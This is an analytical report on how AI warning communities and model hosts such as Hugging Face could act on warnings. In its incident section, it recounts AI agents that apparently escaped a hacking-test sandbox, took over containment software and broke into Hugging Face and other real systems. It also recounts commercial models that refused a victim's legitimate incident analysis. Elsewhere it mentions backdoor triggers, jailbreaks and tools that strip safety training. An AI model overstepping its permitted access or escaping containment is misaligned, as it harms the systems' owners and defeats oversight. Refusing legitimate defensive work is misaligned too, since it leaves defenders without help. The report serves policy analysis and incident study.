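To act on more than one repository, the platform has to find the others. The simplest way is to compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single byte produces a completely different one. In 2024 Hugging Face said it had used a simple hash to check whether two models were the same.

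Hash matching catches exact re-uploads, and it can also catch a file's first upload. If thieves stole a closed model's weights, the developer could give Hugging Face the hashes, and the platform could block uploads of those files without having had the model. This is hypothetical, but it would require very little trust, because a hash reveals nothing about how a model works. The thieves could defeat it by compressing the files first. For the same reason, the hash of an uncensored model's original files wouldn't match any compressed version.

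Lineage records let a platform find more of a model's derivatives. When people upload a derivative to Hugging Face, they can name the model it came from, and the site links the two. A platform warned about one of Mistral's models could use these links to list its known descendants within minutes. The platform needs only the original's name, but it depends on uploaders to fill in the record honestly. 10a Labs couldn't establish the origin of 6.3% of the repositories in its study, mostly repackaged models with new names and no record of a parent. That share is fairly small for models that some companies want removed, but it would probably grow if uploaders learned that a truthful record could get their model taken down.

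*hf derivatives monthly* also misses merged models. Its column for them shows zero for every developer, yet 10a Labs found 547 merges among uncensored models alone. Some derivatives are on other sites. Alibaba, which runs its own hosting platform, ModelScope, claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. TNW treats the larger number with suspicion, and the two companies may count differently.

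Descendants of a vulnerable model don't always share its weakness, so somebody has to test them. A compressed copy very likely will share it, but a fine-tuned model may or may not, and a jailbreak hardly matters for a model that no longer refuses anything. Testing a small share of the repositories on Hugging Face would cover most downloads. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, which would be about 44,000 repositories in August. The list would be shorter for a warning about very large models, since models with more than 100 billion parameters account for only about 1% of downloads (theCUBE Research). But download counts are a poor guide to danger, because a single competent attacker can misuse a rarely downloaded model.

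### Scanning new uploads

Hugging Face already scans uploaded files for malware. Some older model file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, so a model can carry a virus much as an email attachment can. If a warning describes the malicious code, the platform can search for it in every file it hosts and every new upload. Warnings about threats are probably the kind that a platform is best equipped to act on.

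Scanning is much less useful for flaws in a model's behaviour. No pattern in the weights shows that a certain passage of text will get a model to answer dangerous requests, so the platform would have to run the model and try the passage. The number of public models grew by about half a million between January and August 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day, and running even a brief test on all of them would be expensive.

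A platform could test some of the models it hosts. Hugging Face requires documentation once a model passes 10,000 downloads, and it could add a behavioural test at the same point. A warning would make such a test far more useful. If someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears in its input, a tester who doesn't know the phrase has almost no chance of finding the problem, but one who has received it in a warning can check a suspect model in seconds.

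In its report, Partnership on AI considered a different check, in which a host reviews each model's documentation before making the model available. It expected trouble with developers who constantly upload new versions, and worried that the host would become a publisher rather than a neutral platform.

### Labels and notices

A platform can label a model's page the same day it receives a warning, with almost no effort. The label helps only if the platform knows which models are affected and the people who need the label see it. Many never will, because software often fetches a model by name without anyone opening the page. According to The AI Wire, one small model that converts text into numbers for search engines was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026. Programs must have made nearly all of those downloads.

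Hugging Face's existing labels are also patchy. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that only 16.52% of uncensored models carried the site's "Not-For-All-Audience" mark, even though these models averaged 15,461 downloads. That mark is for sensitive content rather than security flaws, so the comparison is loose. Labels that the platform's own staff applied in response to specific warnings would presumably be more consistent.

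Direct notices would be better, but the platform doesn't know whom to write to, because anyone can download an ungated model without an account. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in 2025. It could email all of them, but most would have no connection with the affected model. Partnership on AI observes a similar limit in enforcing rules, where a system that relies on logins works better on people who upload models than on those who download them.

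Writing to the people who have uploaded derivatives of a model looks like the most useful thing a platform can do after the model's release, and it doesn't require taking anything down. Everyone who has published a derivative on Hugging Face has an account there, and many are the only people who can replace their version with a corrected one. People have published 28,531 Qwen models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, and The AI Wire reports that only 54 came from Qwen itself. If Alibaba released corrected Qwen weights, Hugging Face could first ask the busiest converters to redo their versions.

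Labels and mass emails make a flaw public, so the platform would have to hold them until any embargo ended. Even removing a well-known model would alert attackers to a problem with it. During an embargo, Hugging Face could prepare its list of derivatives, draft the notices and test the most popular models. This would help, but early notice would save the platform perhaps a few days, whereas an open-weight developer can use the same time to change a model before release.

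### Copies on other sites

None of these measures affects copies already on people's own disks, and Hugging Face isn't the only place to get a model. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, has its own online catalogue. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that use uncensored models. The instructions for 43% of them mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. So if Hugging Face removed an uncensored model and Ollama didn't, many applications would keep working.

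Some models spread without a hosting platform. In 2024, xAI released its Grok model as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another. Hugging Face pointed out that news of an update or withdrawal then has to reach users some other way.

A sender who wanted to cover the main public sources would therefore have to warn Hugging Face, Ollama, ModelScope and the large cloud companies, which are still few enough to call individually. But ModelScope belongs to Alibaba, which develops some of the strongest open-weight models, and an American member might be reluctant to give Alibaba details of an unfixed flaw.

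### Companies that run the models

Inference providers are in a different position because the model stays on their servers. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists the controls that stop working when people run the weights themselves: limits on use, access restrictions, watermarks and monitoring. An inference provider can apply all of these to its own customers, so it could respond to the passage from the invented example much as a closed developer would. To start, it would need only the passage and a list of affected models.

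Some companies both store models and run inference, and Partnership on AI lists Hugging Face as one of them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, also run open-weight models for customers. The warning community therefore already includes some inference providers, though smaller specialists such as Together AI are outside it.

Inference providers should come ahead of storage platforms for warnings about jailbreaks. Unlike a storage platform, a provider can protect the businesses whose applications it serves, and it can do so quietly while an embargo lasts. Providers should also come first for a warning that a particular group is using an open model to attack companies, provided the group uses a hosted copy. If the group loses its account, it can move to another provider or buy its own hardware, though hardware for the largest models is a serious expense.

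Warnings about malicious files and stolen weights should go first to the storage platform, because it can stop new downloads, while an inference provider can protect only its own service. The choice of whom to warn first is harder for capabilities of concern. An inference provider could restrict a model's dangerous uses and keep offering it for other uses, which is an easier decision than removing it altogether, but anyone determined to misuse the model would download it.

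Not every inference provider would be a suitable recipient. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, some of which it advertises as uncensored. It paid the maker of the Dolphin models, a well-known uncensored family, to produce a version of Mistral's Small 24B model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Other people then published 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face. Venice has the technical means to block a jailbreak, but part of what it sells is access to models that refuse fewer requests. A community open to inference providers in general would have to admit Venice or justify excluding it. It would do better to ask each provider what it has done about misuse on its own service.

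Estimates of how quickly any of these companies would act are mostly guesswork. The argument for putting them first is based on what they can do, but a provider that takes a week to install a filter is not much better than a platform that can't install one.

### How package registries compare

The software registries PyPI and npm also distribute files made by other people, and they have dealt with harmful ones for longer than model-hosting platforms have. In May 2026, malicious versions of Mistral's packages stayed on npm for about three hours, but removal in this one case may have been faster than usual because it was well publicised and involved a well-known company. PyPI quarantined the Mistral project, which stopped people from installing it while administrators investigated.

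Registries also make it easier for users to find out whether they have a malicious or vulnerable version of a package. Each version has a number, and a project normally keeps a list of the versions it depends on. Tools such as npm's audit command check that list against public databases of known problems. A developer who has never heard of a flaw can get an alert the next time the tool runs.

Hugging Face could publish a list of affected models, but few companies keep an inventory of the weights they run that a program could check against it. Hugging Face recommended such inventories in 2024, proposing to extend the "software bill of materials", a list of a program's components, to cover AI models. If these inventories became common, a platform's notice could reach people who had downloaded a model anonymously, because their own software would check the platform's list.

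The speed of package registries is limited evidence for what a model host would do. PyPI and npm remove packages that steal passwords, but they generally leave up a useful package with an ordinary security flaw and rely on an advisory to get people to upgrade. A model that falls for a jailbreak is much more like the package with an ordinary flaw. If Hugging Face followed the registries' example, it would remove a model file that contains a virus within hours, and keep a jailbreakable model online with a notice attached. It would need the warning in both cases, but the jailbreak would be much less urgent.

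### What the platform could report

The platform could also send warnings, because it has records that no single developer has. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) published weekly download histories for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 2.2 billion downloads. Several of the paper's authors work at Hugging Face. A developer warned of a flaw could use such data to see whether downloads were moving from the old version of its model to the corrected one, but not whether anyone had stopped using the old version.

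Hugging Face also measures which AI agents use its site. In June 2026, more than a third of agent activity on the site came from agents it couldn't identify, according to its agent usage dataset. Most of these are probably harmless and just don't send a name. Still, if an unknown agent started collecting uncensored models with strong hacking abilities, Hugging Face would be in the best position to notice.

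The spread of Heretic, a tool that removes safety training from models, shows what early notice from a platform might look like. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new original uncensored models. Hugging Face could have told developers by December that removing safety training no longer took any expertise. 10a Labs published its analysis in September 2026. The analysis used only public pages, so a developer could have done the same, but Hugging Face had more reason than anyone else to watch the whole site.

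The platform's private records would also show which accounts were behind a set of uploads and what else those accounts had downloaded. Sharing these records would raise privacy problems. They also have commercial value, since they show which companies are trying out a competitor's model, and Hugging Face may not stay neutral. In August 2026, *AI model hub Hugging Face exploring sale at $13B valuation* (Riley, 2026) relayed a report that the company was looking for a buyer. Five days later, the Chinese outlet TMTPost reported that Nvidia was buying it for $12.9 billion. Nvidia develops open-weight models, so if it owned Hugging Face, a developer sharing an unrepaired flaw with the platform could be sharing it with a competitor.

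A platform can send warnings without being a member. Hugging Face could report what it sees to the Forum and receive nothing in return, although it would have less reason to keep reporting. It can also report attacks on its own systems, as it had to after an AI agent broke into them in July 2026.

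## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face: who was told, and when

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI, one of the six firms in the Forum's warning community. A member therefore had much of the relevant information, but Hugging Face, the company harmed, was not a member. Both companies have since published dated accounts with enough detail to check what each knew on which day and to ask whether Hugging Face's membership would have made a difference.

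OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. According to the technical report it published on August 26, the models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, looking for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, carried out some of it.

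Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained full control of at least one production machine. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with the models that the public downloads. That was lucky, since altered models could have spread the attack to many other companies.

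### Nine days to an explanation

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort real alerts from noise. The exact day is unclear. On Thursday July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on Saturday July 11. Perhaps the monitoring flagged something on Saturday and staff confirmed an intrusion on Monday.

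The July 16 disclosure described an attack that an autonomous agent had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible. The company suggested that the attacker might be using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. It doesn't seem to have considered that a developer's own test might have gone wrong, which few people would have expected.

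OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attacker had reached any of the data it keeps on the platform. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that either company suspected OpenAI's models at this point.

On Sunday, July 19, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced it to the hacking test and began shutting the test down, but they still had not connected it to Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew an attacker had taken them. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the network name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. That day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that the two cases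 were probably the same incident, and it disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

Tom's Hardware counts ten days from the weekend of the attack to OpenAI's admission. By OpenAI's dates, the private notice came after nine days and the public one after ten. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) dates official communication between the firms from around July 20, which fits OpenAI's dates if the customer enquiry of July 17 doesn't count as official communication.

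In its public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity. This is accurate for the July 19 alert, but that alert concerned OpenAI's systems and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intruder by then.

Several other parties had an interest in knowing, and they heard at very different times:

| Who | What they heard | When |
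|---|---|---|
| JFrog, maker of software that OpenAI used in its test environment | A flaw in that software | July 6 |
| Law enforcement | An attack by an unknown party | By July 16 |
| Other AI developers and the public | The attack, then OpenAI's role in it | July 16, then July 21 |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's role | July 20 |
| Owners of four other online services | Agents had got into a user's account | OpenAI was still notifying them on July 28 |

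JFrog is the only one that heard anything before the attack, and what it received was an ordinary report of a software flaw.

### What membership would have changed

Full membership in the warning community in early July would not have gotten Hugging Face the most important warning, that OpenAI's models were attacking it, any sooner. OpenAI didn't know this before July 20, and it called Hugging Face that day even though Hugging Face wasn't a member.

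Sending information the other way, from Hugging Face to AI developers, is more promising. Hugging Face had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, which was the company best placed to recognise it. If Hugging Face had been able to share its findings in confidence with the big AI developers, someone at OpenAI might have seen the name of the company's own server in them and stopped the test.

This is an inference, and neither company has claimed that a shared channel would have worked. The time it could have saved depends on when Hugging Face found the server name, and OpenAI's report shows only that Hugging Face had it by July 20. The July 16 disclosure describes an analysis that had already extracted "indicators of compromise", traces such as addresses and file names that help others recognise the same attacker. A channel could have saved up to four days if the server name was among them, but at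 most one day if Hugging Face found it on July 19.

Four days' earlier notice would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack had ended on July 13. In this case, the clearest benefit of including Hugging Face would have gone to OpenAI, which was already a member. According to Sabin, OpenAI's agents broke into further parts of the company's own systems on July 19 and read 956 stored secrets. This probably wouldn't have happened if OpenAI had recognised its server on July 16 and halted the test. The owners of the other affected accounts might also have heard sooner.

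Sharing findings could have helped Hugging Face itself only while the attack was still going on. If the Saturday detection date is right, there were about two days in which a message might have led OpenAI to stop it. But responders usually have incomplete information in the first hours of an intrusion, and few teams would pause to write to other companies. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response was slower than it wanted.

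OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke on July 17, but the connection took another three days to make. A question about unfamiliar server names might have revealed it sooner. OpenAI was asking about its own data, though, and Hugging Face had no particular reason to share its evidence with a customer. A warning community would have helped here only if its members routinely shared what they found after an attack, because being able to contact each other was not enough.

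Victims can also share such findings without being members. Hugging Face could have published the server name, as security teams often do with an attacker's addresses, and OpenAI could have found it the same day. But that would have looked like an accusation against OpenAI on thin evidence. A confidential inbox at the Forum, open to any victim and read by all six members, would avoid that problem.

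Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it, and a victim in that position might hesitate to send evidence to a group of companies because the attacker might be in one of them. Here, sending it would have been the right thing to do, because the attacker's owner was in the group and wanted the attack to stop. It would have been a mistake if the attacker had been a malicious insider at a member firm.

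The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the two firms' first accounts described materially different routes into Hugging Face. One would expect this if each firm had seen only its own side of the breach.

### Whether the earlier alerts were worth sharing

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July 11. In late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to agents in the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5 another alert led OpenAI to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of JFrog's software. OpenAI took the affected system offline that day and reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6. The hacking tests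 resumed on July 7.

OpenAI concedes in its report that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than that, but it is probably right. If OpenAI had halted the tests on June 27 and resumed them only once it understood what the agents were doing, it is hard to see how this attack could have happened, even if OpenAI had told no other company.

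OpenAI seems unlikely to have had a legal duty to report at that stage, and Constantin doubts that Europe's reporting rules even cover a model used only internally. The bar for voluntarily telling other companies is much lower, because the Forum wants members to share near misses and signs that a model can act on its own. The Forum has not published a more exact threshold.

By that standard, the events of July 5 clearly qualified, because agents had taken over software that was supposed to help contain them. The late May observation also looks like a near miss, since the whole purpose of the test environment was to keep agents off the internet. The June 27 alert is the hardest to judge. Port scanning triggered it, and because scanning is a routine part of hacking, an on-call responder could reasonably have thought it was expected behavior in a hacking test. The alert looks worse in hindsight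 because it fits with what came before and after.

Nobody outside the Forum can tell whether OpenAI shared any of this. If it didn't, that is probably because the people who decide what to share didn't understand what was happening. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents weren't aware of how the agents were communicating with one another or how much it mattered.

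How OpenAI classified the problem may also have affected whom it told. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. People who find a security flaw normally tell the vendor, and OpenAI told JFrog within a day. But the breach also showed that a model will break through its own containment to finish a task. That finding matters to every company that runs similar tests, and there is no record of OpenAI sharing it with them.

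Later events give some evidence of what the other message could have achieved. After OpenAI's announcement of July 21, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, in exercises that were supposed to be fictional. Anthropic then urged other developers to run similar reviews. Sabin notes that Meta also disclosed after the breach that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing.

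If OpenAI had told the other members in confidence about the late May observation, Anthropic might have found its April cases in June. This is also an inference, and a private note about one odd test would have been much less alarming than front-page news of a break-in. But Anthropic and Meta were already members, so for this part of the events the community needed to share sooner, and adding Hugging Face would have made no difference.

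An early warning might have helped Hugging Face too, though probably not much. Hugging Face would have learned from a notice on July 6 that AI agents in a test had taken over a piece of software and might reach the internet. The notice wouldn't have mentioned Hugging Face, because neither the June alert nor the July one, as OpenAI describes them, pointed there. Nor would it have described the weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems that the agents later used, since nobody knew about them yet. Hugging Face could have put more people on call that weekend, but only if it treated a vague notice about another company's test as urgent. If a community sent out every such notice, its members would soon learn to ignore them.

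OpenAI now plans to specify which kinds of model behaviour its staff must escalate and who decides whether to notify affected parties. These changes are sensible, but they would help most when OpenAI can already identify a victim, and there was no such victim on July 6.

### The models that refused to help

Besides warnings, Hugging Face needed the large developers to let it use their models to investigate the breach. It wanted to work out what the attacker had done by running AI models over the attacker's log of more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone preparing one, so they blocked the requests.

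The July 16 disclosure didn't identify the models. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Hugging Face later named them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". So a member of the warning community did hinder the investigation, though a different member's models had caused the damage.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. With its help, the team reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. (The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said on television that they had used Nvidia's modified version of the model. The disclosure lists Z.ai's original.)

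Vetted membership would not automatically have got Hugging Face past the refusals. The Forum's agreement covers information, and nothing public suggests that it gives anyone access to a model with fewer safeguards. Developers decide on such access themselves. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security teams use of its models with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI brought Hugging Face into it after the breach. Anthropic had started a Cyber Verification Program by April 2026, according to *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a complaint by a user who had only wanted to know about settings in a tool for managing code. It isn't known whether Hugging Face had applied to either programme before July.

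Membership could still have helped indirectly. Checking that an organisation is a genuine defender takes time, and a company under attack has little of it. A community that had already vetted Hugging Face could have vouched for it, and developers could have agreed in advance to unlock their models for any vetted member facing an intrusion. Someone would have to negotiate this new benefit of membership. A developer could also offer the same access directly to any company that passes the developer's own checks, with no community involved.

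Even with full access, Hugging Face might have preferred GLM-5.2. Because it ran the model on its own servers, none of the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, left the company. If it had used an unlocked OpenAI model, it would have unknowingly sent evidence to the company whose agents had broken in. This incident is unusual, but any victim that uses a model run by an outside supplier has to trust that supplier with its secrets while responding to a breach.

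Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. It added that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. The advice is good for companies with the hardware and engineers to follow it. A smaller firm in the same position would probably have had no alternative when commercial models refused to help, and access to those models matters more to such firms than it did to Hugging Face.

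The Record asked whether OpenAI would have identified the attack at all without this analysis. OpenAI probably would have learned that its agents were misbehaving, because its own alert on July 19 didn't depend on Hugging Face. But it might have taken much longer to identify the victim and work out how far the agents had got, because the match on July 20 relied on Hugging Face knowing which credentials the attacker had taken.

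### What Delangue asked for

Hugging Face responded in a fairly friendly way when it learned who was responsible. On July 21 Delangue said that he saw no malicious intent. In a statement included in OpenAI's announcement, he thanked the company for its collaboration and argued that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

On July 25, after meeting OpenAI executives, he publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces so that researchers anywhere could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported. On CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he explained that traces record what engineers asked the agents to do and what steps the agents then took, which would show whether a person, a system or the AI had made the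 mistake. In the same appearance, he called for a legal duty to disclose cyberattacks by AI agents.

Like Delangue, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman called for more detail (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI answered on July 24 that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish its lessons "for everyone", but it gave no date. It repeated much of this after Delangue's post.

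The report came out on August 26, about six weeks after the attack. In it, OpenAI lists the events by date and admits to missed signals, which is more than many companies publish after a breach. But the report is OpenAI's own summary of the traces, so outside researchers can't use it to check OpenAI's interpretation. OpenAI also gave two organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, a role in assessing the models' behaviour, with a promise that they would publish their findings independently. This partly meets Delangue's request, but he had asked for access for everyone.

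The computing power is more doubtful. On July 31 Delangue spoke of "good conversations" with OpenAI, but Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, considered it unclear whether OpenAI would ever provide it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, reported in September that the chipmaker Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, which may now need OpenAI's computing power less.

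Delangue demanded publication, so a sender might reasonably wonder whether Hugging Face would respect a warning community's embargo. The company's conduct in July is mildly reassuring. It closed the holes in its systems before announcing the attack, left the OpenAI server name out of its public post, and let OpenAI announce its own role on July 21. But it had to keep OpenAI's role secret for only a day, and an embargo on a flaw in a widely used model could last for weeks.

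## What each new member costs in trust

Even if the Forum were satisfied that Hugging Face could keep a secret for months, admitting the company might leave the six existing members worse off. This harm is usually called dilution, a term that covers several problems. A new member might leak a warning. Existing members might become less frank with more members listening. The new member might receive warnings without ever sending any, or use them to compete. These problems need separate treatment because a penalty for leaking does nothing about a member that has quietly stopped sharing.

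### The arithmetic of leaks

In the simplest case, a warning goes to n members, and each independently leaks it with the same probability p. The chance that nobody leaks it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Nobody knows the real p, so the table uses two illustrative values.

| Members | Chance of a leak if p is 2% | Added by one more member | Chance of a leak if p is 0.5% | Added by one more member |
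|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 1.8 points | 3% | 0.5 points |
| 40 | 55% | 0.9 points | 18% | 0.4 points |
| 120 | 91% | 0.2 points | 45% | 0.3 points |

With a 2% chance of a leak per member, more than half of all warnings would leak from a group of 40. For that group to have the same 11% risk as a group of six, p would have to fall to about 0.3%.

Adding a member changes whether a warning leaks only if the new member leaks it and no existing member does. If each of the n existing members and the new one leaks independently with probability p, the chance of this is p(1 − p)^n. Admission is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds that probability times the harm of a leak. If a leaked jailbreak would do $10 million of damage and p is 2%, the benefit of sharing that one warning with a seventh member has to exceed about $177,000, compared with only about $89,000 for a forty-first.

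The forty-first member adds little risk only because the secret has probably leaked already. In that case the newcomer also gains less, since early notice is worth little once attackers have the same information. The two effects roughly cancel, so a large group's size is not a reason to let everybody in. Whatever the size of the group, a newcomer is worth admitting if the good it could do with a warning that stays secret exceeds about p times the harm of a leak.

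The formula treats each member as a single actor, but any employee who reads a warning could leak it. Ryan Naraine, a security journalist, recalls in his newsletter Security Conversations that he warned in 2008 about a "rogue employee" at one of the firms that would get early notice of flaws in Microsoft's software. If 200 people at Amazon read a warning and five at Mistral do, Amazon may well be the bigger risk. The formula also keeps p fixed as the group grows, although a leaker in a larger group is harder to identify and so has less to fear.

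The formula's most serious omission is candour. It assumes that somebody has already sent a warning, so a community whose members had stopped sending anything would have no leaks and would get a perfect score.

### Microsoft's early notices

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) is a good test of the formula. Since 2008 it has given security companies advance details of flaws in Microsoft's products so they can protect their customers by the time a patch comes out. It had 47 partners by July 2009, according to Microsoft (2009), and around 100 by 2025.

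The one confirmed leak came in 2012. On March 15, two days after Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows, code for attacking the flaw appeared in public. The code could crash a machine but not take it over. Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) noted that the code appeared to match information MAPP partners had received. In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* announced unspecified tighter controls and the removal of Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security vendor, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* links the removal to the March code.

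The 2025 case did far more damage, but the evidence for a leak is weaker. In May a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a weakness in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-management software, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft scheduled the patch for July 8. It notified partners on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Probes Leak in Early Alert System*, and attacks began on July 7. Hackers eventually breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

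SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* reports that Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys details of flaws from researchers, believes the attackers got the details through MAPP. If he is right, the June 24 notice is the most likely source, because anyone working from the July 7 notice would have had only hours to build an attack. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) adds that at least three Chinese groups attacked at about the same time, which experts also took as a sign of a leak.

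There are other explanations. Claims Journal (2025) reports that Microsoft spoke of "multiple working theories" and has not publicly blamed any partner. The contest had also shown other hackers that SharePoint was worth examining. ProPublica reports that attackers found a way around the July 8 patch, so some of the damage would probably have happened even if every partner had kept quiet.

In 2021, between these two cases, Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese partners of leaking flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign. If the SharePoint case counts as one suspected leaker, that makes one confirmed leaker and at least three suspected ones. Very roughly, if MAPP averaged 75 partners over 17 years, or 1,275 partner-years, the confirmed case alone gives a rate of less than 0.1% per partner per year, and all four give about 0.3%. Partners receive notices every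 month, so the rate per notice would be lower.

So an illustrative p of 2% per warning is probably too pessimistic for a vetted group. But these are only the leaks that somebody noticed, and a partner that passed a flaw to a careful spy agency might never come under suspicion. The worst case also seems to matter more than the average, since two of the suspected MAPP leaks preceded worldwide hacking campaigns and the confirmed one led to code that crashed unpatched computers.

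### Members who would leak together

Independence clearly fails in MAPP. Since 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies to report the software flaws they discover to a government ministry within 48 hours. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, found that China's foreign intelligence service can see those reports. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies in MAPP, 12 of which were official "technical support units" for a vulnerability database that the intelligence service runs. Ten of the 12 had the top rank, which requires submitting at least 20 flaws a year.

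If 19 companies each had an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 32%. If they all faced the same government demand and all responded the same way, it would be 2%. So for a given p, the formula overstates the risk from companies under a common law. But such a law probably raises p a great deal for all of them, and expelling one or two would barely help, because the government could get the same information from the rest.

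Microsoft responded to the law rather than to individual companies. In July 2025 it stopped giving proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, to partners in countries that require such reports. Those partners would instead receive a general written description at the same time as the patch. Under Microsoft's current, slightly more generous rules, they get general information six hours before the patch, while partners without a reporting duty can get guidance 24 hours or five days ahead.

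Microsoft's decision not to expel these companies altogether has some support. They protect users in China who run Microsoft's software. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that it was still good to have them in the programme because their membership reveals something about China's abilities. He also thought there had been too little checking of which partners behave responsibly.

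For an AI warning community, this matters mostly for Chinese open-weight developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba. (Alibaba was a MAPP partner in 2025.) The 2021 rules were written for software flaws, and it is unclear whether they also cover jailbreaks or dangerous abilities. A cautious sender would assume they might. Mistral and Hugging Face aren't Chinese companies, so this risk is no reason to exclude them.

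### Less candour, more free riding

MAPP shows much less about candour, because Microsoft sends nearly all the sensitive information. Microsoft has a strong reason to keep notifying partners even after one of them leaks, because doing so protects its own customers. OpenAI would get no such benefit from telling Mistral about a jailbreak. It would be helping a competitor's customers in the hope that Mistral might share warnings in return.

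The Frontier Model Forum describes its sharing as reciprocal, so candour is easily lost. Suppose six members each share ten findings a year, and a seventh joins. If each of the six now holds back one finding, the newcomer has to contribute six of equal value to make up for the loss. Even a willing newcomer might not manage this, because members are likely to hold back their most sensitive findings first.

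A leak can also make people who had nothing to do with it less candid. Before Microsoft named DPTech as the source in 2012, suspicion fell on Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who discovered the flaw, and on the Zero Day Initiative, which had bought it from him. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* recounts that both denied leaking it. They had found and reported the flaw, but spent weeks under suspicion for someone else's breach. A developer that expects the same treatment may prefer to fix a flaw without telling anyone.

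Economists have long studied the related problem of free riding. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to undersupply a shared good, because each member gets only a small part of the benefit of its own contribution and hopes that others will contribute instead. In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied similar reasoning to computer security. In their mathematical model, firms that agree to share security information have a reason to withhold their own and rely on everyone else's, unless something rewards sharing.

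These results are theoretical and don't give the group size at which sharing starts to fail. There is little direct evidence on how group size affects sharing. FIRST, with 820 teams, doesn't help much, because nobody knows how much more they would share if there were only 20.

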